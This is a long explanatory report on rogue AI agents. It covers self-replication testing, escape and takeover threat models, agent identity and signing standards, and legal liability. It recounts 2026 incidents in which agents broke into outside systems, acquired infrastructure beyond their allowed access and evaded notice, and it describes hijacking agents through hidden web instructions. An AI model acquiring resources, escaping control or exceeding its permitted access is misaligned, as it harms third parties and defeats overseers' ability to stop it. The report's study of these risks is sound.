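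AISI tests these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. It first tested five leading models and found that they could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves and copy a model's files past simple security, but struggled with the identity checks that companies run on new customers. On 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and that two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

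The test conditions were easier than the real world. AISI ran everything in a sandbox, simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could, and tested each step separately. A real agent would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the time. Retrying a failed step would improve its odds, but each attempt would give a bank or hosting company another chance to notice.

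AISI similarly concludes that a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, while one that can do them all still might not. It judged that models were unlikely to replicate in the real world at the time, but that was more than a year ago and models have improved a great deal since, so the result is no longer very reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got hold of a machine and a storage account outside the company, but their model still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end their runs.

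Some researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, for a system that could do all of this and also break into well-defended networks for weeks or months without human direction. It would have to maintain its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, acquire money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve itself. No such system is known to exist. The length of task that AI systems could complete has doubled every seven or eight months in the past, and extending that trend puts the arrival of a HACCA between 2028 and 2030. METR has since measured faster growth, which would make the date earlier, but systems that succeed on test tasks may not be able to evade defenders for months.

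A hidden operator might choose to give up control because setting up servers for an agent or restarting it after a shutdown leaves traces each time. An agent that does this itself exposes its operator less, but is also harder for the operator to stop. Researchers who study HACCAs don't expect early ones to escape control easily, because an agent would have to support itself, stick to its own aims and resist everyone trying to shut it down. They suggest countermeasures such as stricter checks on who rents computing power and opens financial accounts. These are sensible places to start, since an agent without a vendor still needs hardware and electricity, but the researchers describe their proposals as preliminary and unvalidated.

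### Plans for losing control, and what people have rehearsed

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) set out a response plan in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Under their plan, governments and developers would agree on what counts as a warning sign, developers would set rules for when to raise the alarm and regularly practise following them, and both would prepare ways to contain a system quickly. They warn that containment may fail if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

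They also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of five warning levels that might help. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in production. The incidents of July 2026 don't fit neatly on this scale, because they began in controlled tests but affected real companies and people.

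*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers only catastrophic cases and divides them into those in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible. Since nobody could fix the second kind afterwards, preparing for it means restricting now what an AI system could attack. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, and the Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

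Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor of Berkeley do not think that recent events call for plans on this scale, the Indian Express reports. They point out that the agents were still working on tasks people had given them, that humans could intervene, and that there is little evidence of agents with lasting goals of their own. They concede that companies have applied basic controls less well than the two had expected. The evidence from July supports their point that people could still stop the agents, although somebody first had to notice them.

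In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the most senior members of the American National Security Council and recommend a response to an acute crisis involving advanced AI. Such exercises may help a president's advisers, but companies control most of the means of stopping an agent, and their on-call engineers are the ones who use them. The drills for developers that Somani and colleagues recommend would be closer to those engineers' work. At OpenAI on 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests.

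## Requiring agents to carry an identity

Finding an agent's operator would be much easier if the agent carried identification. The canary protocol is for agents that never registered anywhere. Other proposals would have agents identify themselves in advance, so that anyone they harm knows whom to contact.

### What an identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's continuous session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or because a stranger has hijacked one of them. The ID would consist of a unique string and attached information, such as a description of the system,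 a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

Those last links matter most for tracing. In one scenario, a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and it starts sub-agents at several AI companies. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and get the user's details from the company that runs it. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could perhaps find the user by tracing network addresses, though more slowly.

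Their case for using IDs to stop an agent is stronger. A website can block an agent that floods it with junk, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If every site received the same ID, the company running the agent would get several complaints about one instance and could shut it down, even if its user wasn't paying attention.

Chan and colleagues argue that people who deal with AI systems often can't find out whether a system is trustworthy, whom to investigate after an incident, or whom to ask for a shutdown. They want IDs only in some settings. For example, governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an agent makes a large payment, and services that let agents contact people could do the same. For now, they recommend limited experiments in which agents without IDs keep their access, perhaps at a slower rate.

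### Showing that a person gave permission

An ID doesn't show that anyone authorised what the agent did. Many online services handle permission with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. The program instead receives a token that carries certain rights. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth suits agents badly. Either the agent reuses its user's token, so the service can't tell the two apart, or it gets a permanent key with far too many rights.

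*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth to give services information about the human user. Users would delegate authority to agents through tokens and could set rules for all their agents in one place. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) describes a similar extension that also records who delegated to whom.

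Long chains of delegation make it hard to verify who authorized an agent's action. If a finance manager asks an agent to pay the month's invoices, that agent might pass the transfers to a second agent, which uses a third to send them to the bank. The bank would then need a way to check that the manager had agreed to the transfers. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain verify it back to the person who started it. Even a fully verified chain would prove only what the manager permitted, and permission to pay invoices would also cover paying a fraudster's invoice.

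### One signed request, from key to check

Signed web requests are further along. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how they work. Thibault Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major for Google. In this invented example, a company's travel assistant visits a museum's ticket site.

1. The company generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
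2. A customer asks for Saturday's ticket prices. The assistant's software prepares a request to the museum and signs part of it with the private key. The signed part includes the museum's domain, the company's web address, the times of signing and expiry, and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The museum's server reads the company's address from the request and fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
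4. The server finds the key with the matching fingerprint, then uses it to check the signature. It also checks that the signature hasn't expired.
5. If everything matches, the server can log the request under the directory's address. The museum decides whether to let the agent in, slow it down or block it.

The check proves that someone who holds a key published by the company signed that part of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol doesn't include the customer's identity, and the draft advises against keys tied to one person because sites could use them for tracking. To find the customer, the museum would have to ask the company, which is still much less work than sending a canary to every vendor that might host the model.

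The minimum signature covers the museum's domain but not the particular page or the contents of a form. Anyone who obtains the signature can attach it to a different request to the museum until it expires, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. The museum could do this too, so a log entry with a minimum signature would be poor evidence in a dispute over what the agent sent. The company can also sign the page address and a hash of the contents, but the draft doesn't require it.

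In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, end users direct what Cloudflare calls "signed agents", but the platform the agents run on usually signs their requests. Cloudflare checks the signatures and sets the policy that these agents must follow. Its public list of bots also labels a bot "direct" if its operator controls it and "intermediary" if end users can control it.

### Where the proposals stand

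| Proposal | What a service would learn | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IDs for instances (Chan and colleagues) | Which session it is dealing with, and that session's history | Research proposal |
| Delegation by token (*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*) | Which user gave the agent authority | Research proposal |
| OIDC-A (Nagabhushanaradhya) | The same, plus the chain of delegation | One author's proposed specification |
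| Signed requests (Meunier and Major) | Which web address vouches for the key | Draft standard, already in some use |
| NIST's project | Which agent acted, and for whom | Planned |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on authenticating bots in October 2025. The group had until 30 April 2026 to submit its specifications for approval. It missed that deadline by months, adopting Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September. A separate draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would add a card on which an agent states its identity, purpose and keys.

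NIST, the American standards agency, is at an earlier stage. Its draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how organisations should issue and revoke the agent's keys. The proposed demonstration project would look at logs that connect an action to an agent's identity and then to the human who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses but still describes the project as planned.

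The evidence consists mostly of designs. Signed requests are in use, but no published trial appears to have measured how often any of these schemes led a victim to the operator of a harmful agent.

### How many agents identify themselves

The evidence on what companies do now is better. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as it stood at the end of 2025.

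| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on how they behave on websites | 16 |
| Publish a stable name and network addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| Present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose what they are without documenting it. They asked the companies for corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents. More agents may have begun signing since then.

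Some companies don't want their agents to stand out. Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant. Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that "structured requirements may be needed".

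The figures support that conclusion for large commercial products, but the companies behind those products are already easy to find. The index covers only products that work with little setup and are popular or come from prominent companies, so it can't show how a personal agent on a rented server behaves, and such agents are much harder to trace.

### Operators who opt out

Meunier and Major accept that an attacker has no reason to sign anything. They designed their protocol for honest bots whose operators want them to be recognised by sites, and an agent with a bad reputation can drop its address and set up another. They also warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests have none.

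Proponents reply that services can refuse or limit service to agents that don't identify themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest that a phone company could refuse to connect them and that a website could limit how many requests they make. But the service first has to know that it is dealing with an agent. For this, Chan and colleagues propose CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from software, until there is a more reliable way for people to prove they are human. They admit that software is getting better at passing these tests.

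A requirement for agents could then become a requirement for everyone. That would change little at a bank, which already knows its customers, but a lot on a discussion forum where people post under invented names, so Chan and colleagues are right to start with payments. But a rule that covered only payments would not have affected MJ Rathbun, which needed only a blog and a GitHub account.

MJ Rathbun also ran on its operator's own virtual machine, and Chan and colleagues haven't worked out a scheme for agents run that way. They suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites automatically. Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the website, so a similar service for agents might not identify the operator either.

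Escaped agents are another gap in identity requirements. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from a machine that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had signed all its official traffic, the agents' requests would presumably have gone out unsigned.

### Stolen keys and the example of code signing

Software companies have signed their programs for decades. A certificate authority checks the company's identity and issues a certificate, which Windows uses to verify that a program came from that company and that nobody has altered it. Malware authors got around this by stealing signing keys. Stuxnet installed components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. The signatures were valid, but they identified the companies whose keys had been stolen. The certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate in July 2010, and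 within days researchers found a component signed with JMicron's key.

Signed requests are weaker than code signing in two ways. Nobody has to check who is behind a key directory, and the draft provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can only remove the key from the directory, and sites may keep accepting it until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. Ghifiardi's test service cancelled a key in under a second, because the service that accepted the key had also issued it. But a signed request expires, usually within a day, while a signed program can circulate for years.

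An attacker may not need the key. If an attacker takes over a travel assistant through instructions hidden in a web page, the assistant's platform will still sign the harmful requests. The signature then leads to the right platform and perhaps the right account, but the customer did nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations, and that an ID should probably never be the only evidence.

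### Anonymous bots with good reasons

The strongest opposition inside the IETF came from people who want to protect anonymity. In the IETF's 2025 minutes of a meeting in Montréal, Daniel Gillmor gives the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, that checks what price a shop shows an anonymous customer. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it a better price. Eric Rescorla defended anonymous browsing and wanted the group to work on protecting sites from heavy traffic rather than telling individual bots apart. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, concluded that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter.

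In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) later offered an alternative. A bot registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether it meets some standard, such as belonging to a registered company. The bot can then prove to a website that the anchor has approved it, without revealing which customer it is. The site can limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't link a bot's visits to each other or block that bot by name. The anchor can't connect a visit to a customer either. Rescorla and Barnes caution that the design has not yet had significant security analysis.

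This would suit Consumer Reports, but it would be little help to someone harmed by an agent. The victim would learn that the visitor was one of an anchor's customers, but nobody could tell which one. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system doesn't support auditing a bot's behaviour. No design can fully satisfy both the price checker and the victim, so it is probably sensible to let agents read public pages anonymously and ask for an identity when they move money. The IETF's agenda for July 2026 gave the two approaches 40 minutes each, but the group has so far adopted only signed requests.

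Identifying agents also creates privacy risks for their users. Chan and colleagues note that sites could record an agent's ID to learn its user's preferences over time, as they do with cookies, and that a government could force a company to reveal who is behind an ID.

### Who decides which agents to trust

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests in principle but objects that the current arrangement lets Cloudflare decide which agents get in. Gillmor similarly feared a fast lane for well-resourced companies. Mark Nottingham, who presented the original case for the work in Montréal, acknowledged that bots build up reputations over time, which could favour a few of them. Earlier in the same meeting, Meunier had said the work was also meant to give bots fair access to the internet.

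The protocol needs no central registry, since anyone with a website can publish a key and any site can check it. But a small shop owner will not assess thousands of unfamiliar addresses, and will probably leave deciding which bots to trust to a company like Cloudflare. Anonymous credentials don't remove the problem. Rescorla and Barnes say their system works most simply with a few anchors, and those anchors would decide which bots qualify.

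## Who answers in law for what an agent did

Nobody can sue an agent or send it to prison, so a court has to find a person or company to hold responsible. That may be the operator, the developer of the model or harness, the hosting company, or an outsider who steered the agent. A prosecutor or victim has to prove different things against each, mostly about what someone intended or should have foreseen.

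### The student who lost control of his worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm to show how weak security was on the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether the computer already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would make their machines falsely report one, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often these checks would happen. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

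A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. He appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended to cause damage as well as gain access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that they only had to prove he intended the unauthorized access. The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss. The judges did not think this wording settled the question, so they looked at its history. In 1984 Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" before the access only. Morris met the intent requirement because he had designed his worm to enter computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. He was sentenced to three years' probation,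 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

Morris didn't pick the individual machines his worm broke into. An operator who tells an agent to find vulnerable servers and break into them is in much the same position, even if the agent chooses every target and does more damage than he wanted. The same reasoning should also cover a stranger who hides instructions in a web page to make somebody else's agent break in. Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had committed it himself.

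### When nobody intended the break-in

*Morris* is much less useful against an operator who never meant the agent to enter anyone's computer. The Second Circuit relied on a Senate report saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Orin Kerr, a law professor, noted in the *New York University Law Review* that most laws of this kind require the defendant to have known both that he was accessing a computer and that he lacked authorization. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, said in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that he would not consider a CFAA charge for the recent incidents under the current statute.

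Others think existing law might apply to the companies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, they would read like a confession. That conveys how serious the conduct was, but replacing the agent with an employee also adds intentions that courts can often attribute to the employer. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Los Angeles Times (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, 2026) that an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to a company.

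Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer also quoted by CyberScoop, argues that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know. His argument has some statistical support. If one run in a thousand leads to a break-in, a company that starts 10,000 runs can be 99.995% sure of at least one. But criminal courts usually require knowledge of a particular act. A builder who puts up enough towers can be nearly certain that a worker will die, but that doesn't make him guilty of knowingly killing anyone. Kajunju's argument better fits recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk.

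Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points out that one provision of the CFAA has a recklessness standard, and suggests it could apply to a company that disables safeguards while leaving a network connection open. This is doubtful, because the provision requires intentional access and applies recklessness only to the resulting damage. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must show a violation, and the statute bars suits over negligently designed software.

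A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October would fill much of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The bill was still pending in November.

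### What a victim or prosecutor has to prove

The table gives a simplified picture of American law as it stands, without the bill.

| Who | For a hacking conviction | For damages |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Intended the unauthorized access | Took too little care, and this caused a foreseeable loss |
| Developer | Intended the access, or knowingly helped someone who did | Designed or tested the agent carelessly, or sold a defective product |
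| Hosting company | Knowingly helped | Usually, knew what the machine was doing and failed to act |
| Person who steered the agent | Meant it to get in | Gave the instruction, and the instruction caused the loss |

One company can have several of these roles. In July, OpenAI was the operator, the developer and the vendor, so its opponents don't have to argue about which of the three was at fault. With most agents, the operator will blame the model and the developer will blame how the operator used it.

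### Negligence, and the defence that the AI did it

A negligence claim doesn't require intent. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. Ordinary care with an agent might mean giving it only the passwords it needs, watching what it does and stopping it when an alarm goes off. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them such care and failed to take it, and that this failure caused a foreseeable loss.

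Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it came about. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents in the tests were scanning networks and getting into systems they weren't supposed to use. That makes a break-in to an outside system much easier to foresee, even though OpenAI could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face launched from a third company's machine.

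American courts often refuse to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss to a stranger. This makes it harder to recover damages for a break-in, because the victim typically loses only staff time and business. Someone whom an agent physically injures would have a much simpler case.

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also removes one possible defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text at Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Those three verbs probably do not cover a company that only rents out a server.

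AB 316 bars operators from arguing that an agent acted on its own, but it doesn't make anyone liable. The victim still has to prove the whole case, and the section expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It may prove very narrow, because an operator can still argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did, using nearly the same evidence that would have supported the banned argument. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

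Contracts between the companies involved decide which of them pays. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A stranger harmed by the agent never agreed to those terms, so they shouldn't prevent the stranger from suing the provider. But a customer that has paid for the harm may well be unable to recover any of that money from the provider.

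### Treating an agent as a defective product

Product liability lets someone harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving carelessness. Hawley wants this for AI, and told a Senate hearing that agents are "a product" like any other, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), so it may help to settle the question there. However, that case concerns a chatbot's effect on its users rather than an agent breaking into a stranger's computer.

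The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) classifies software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over evidence, and has to presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules should help people harmed by agents, because somebody else usually holds the transcripts that would explain what happened. Even if a third party contributed to the damage, the manufacturer's liability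 isn't reduced. For example, if an agent is defective because it obeys instructions hidden in an email, its maker can't reduce its liability by blaming the sender.

However, the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they didn't use professionally. A data leak alone is not grounds for a claim. It is also hard to see what product had been placed on the market, because most of the agents that broke in ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

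The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, which may cover some harnesses. It is also aimed at manufacturers and sellers, so an ordinary operator would answer under national negligence law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims easier to prove.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

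All of these claims depend on records, and the Medicare breach shows how easily the records could have been missing. An OpenAI agent entered the Australian health insurer's statistics portal on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* says OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing old runs. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would probably never have found the breach. Australia probably wouldn't have found it either, since OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

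OpenAI had no general legal duty to keep such logs for a fixed period, as far as is publicly known. The EU's AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but that duty doesn't apply yet, and many personal and research agents would fall outside the category. Once a company can expect a lawsuit or an investigation, it generally has to preserve the relevant evidence. Fifteen US state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to keep everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter can't recover evidence a company has already deleted, and it can't be sent to an unknown operator.

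The reporting rules have gaps too. Data breach laws mostly require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, couldn't report one it hadn't noticed. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably met neither test.

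Without a clear duty to report the breach, OpenAI waited until 10 September, about four weeks after documenting it, to email an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it is better to report with partial information.

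OpenAI now supports mandatory reporting. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. A legal deadline would help most with companies like OpenAI, which keep records and have something to lose. Australia's own nine-day delay suggests that a deadline for the company would solve only part of the problem, because the report also has to reach someone who will read it.

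### Investigations and lawsuits after the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement. No AI company appears to have been criminally charged over the 2026 incidents. In September, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that his bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, the Los Angeles Times reports. Under that approach, the FBI would be unlikely to pursue OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion.

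The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. It plans to demand information and testimony, including from METR, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as telling customers that tests are secure when they aren't, without proving that anyone intended a break-in. It had announced no findings when it confirmed the investigation.

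On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed the first lawsuit over the intrusion. It wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The group claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. That harm is much less direct than having one's servers broken into. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

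California's suit of 16 November is more formidable. It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community, so the state doesn't need to find a victim with a large bill. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. OpenAI says it spends more than that every day searching its records for further incidents. The state may well count violations differently, but the court orders and the profits probably matter more than the penalties.

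An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October, and Kwon apologised. The government has been considering whether the breach broke Australian law and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. None of these proceedings in either country appears to have produced a judgment or settlement by the end of November.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Headlines and a Senate hearing have called these agents "rogue". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objects to the word because he says it evokes "science fiction fantasies". He says the attack was the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. His office says OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also dislikes treating agents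 as people. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports him saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

Ferguson's comparison doesn't fit the July attack, because nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI has called its models' behaviour unexpected and unprecedented. If that is right, rules based on fault have a problem, because a company can take reasonable care against everything it can foresee and its agent may still cause harm in some other way. The victim would then bear the loss, even though the company chose to run the agent and stood to gain from it.

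Bonta has the better argument about the July incident. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its models from hacking, and it restarted the tests after agents had taken over an internal server. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's complaint that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. That complaint doesn't help OpenAI much, because a problem every lab knows about is foreseeable. The Medicare breach is less clear, because that agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test, and it got in before the June alert.

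Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to the owner of a tiger who put no lock on the cage. But in most American states, the keeper of a wild animal must pay for the injuries it causes even if he locked the cage properly. A similar rule for the most capable agents would make the argument about foresight largely unnecessary. It would also make a university running a careful experiment pay for harm it could not have prevented, so it would be sensible to limit the rule to agents with dangerous abilities. Even the EU's directive is less strict than the rule for wild animals, because it normally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

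### A careless operator, and one nobody can find

Suppose the agent that copied the small shop's customer list belonged to a rival shopkeeper in California. He had told it to research the competition, with no mention of passwords in his messages, and left it running overnight. It found an employee's leaked password, logged in and posted the list online.

A prosecutor would struggle to show that he intended the login, unless the transcripts revealed that he had watched the agent log in the night before and let it carry on. In a civil case, the shop's owner would argue that he gave an agent free run of the internet without supervising it. AB 316 stops him from answering that the agent acted autonomously. He could still say he didn't foresee a break-in, though that is harder to believe after the publicity of 2026. Because her losses are financial, she would also have to persuade the court that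 he owed her a duty to prevent them. If she succeeded, and the court put her losses at $40,000 but held the shop a quarter responsible for ignoring the leaked password, she would get $30,000.

If she doesn't know whose agent it was, California lets her sue an unnamed "Doe" defendant and add the name later. The state itself included 100 Does in its case against OpenAI. With the court's permission, she could subpoena account records from a vendor or hosting company, if she can work out which one to ask and it still has them. The account may belong to someone whose identity the operator stole. She could try suing the vendor, but she would have to show that it failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the theft.

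If the agent ran on an open-weight model on a rented server, there may be no vendor to sue, leaving the hosting company as the only business she could sue. The company probably owes her nothing for the theft itself. But if she tells it what the server is doing and it leaves the server running, she may have a claim for any harm the agent does after that.
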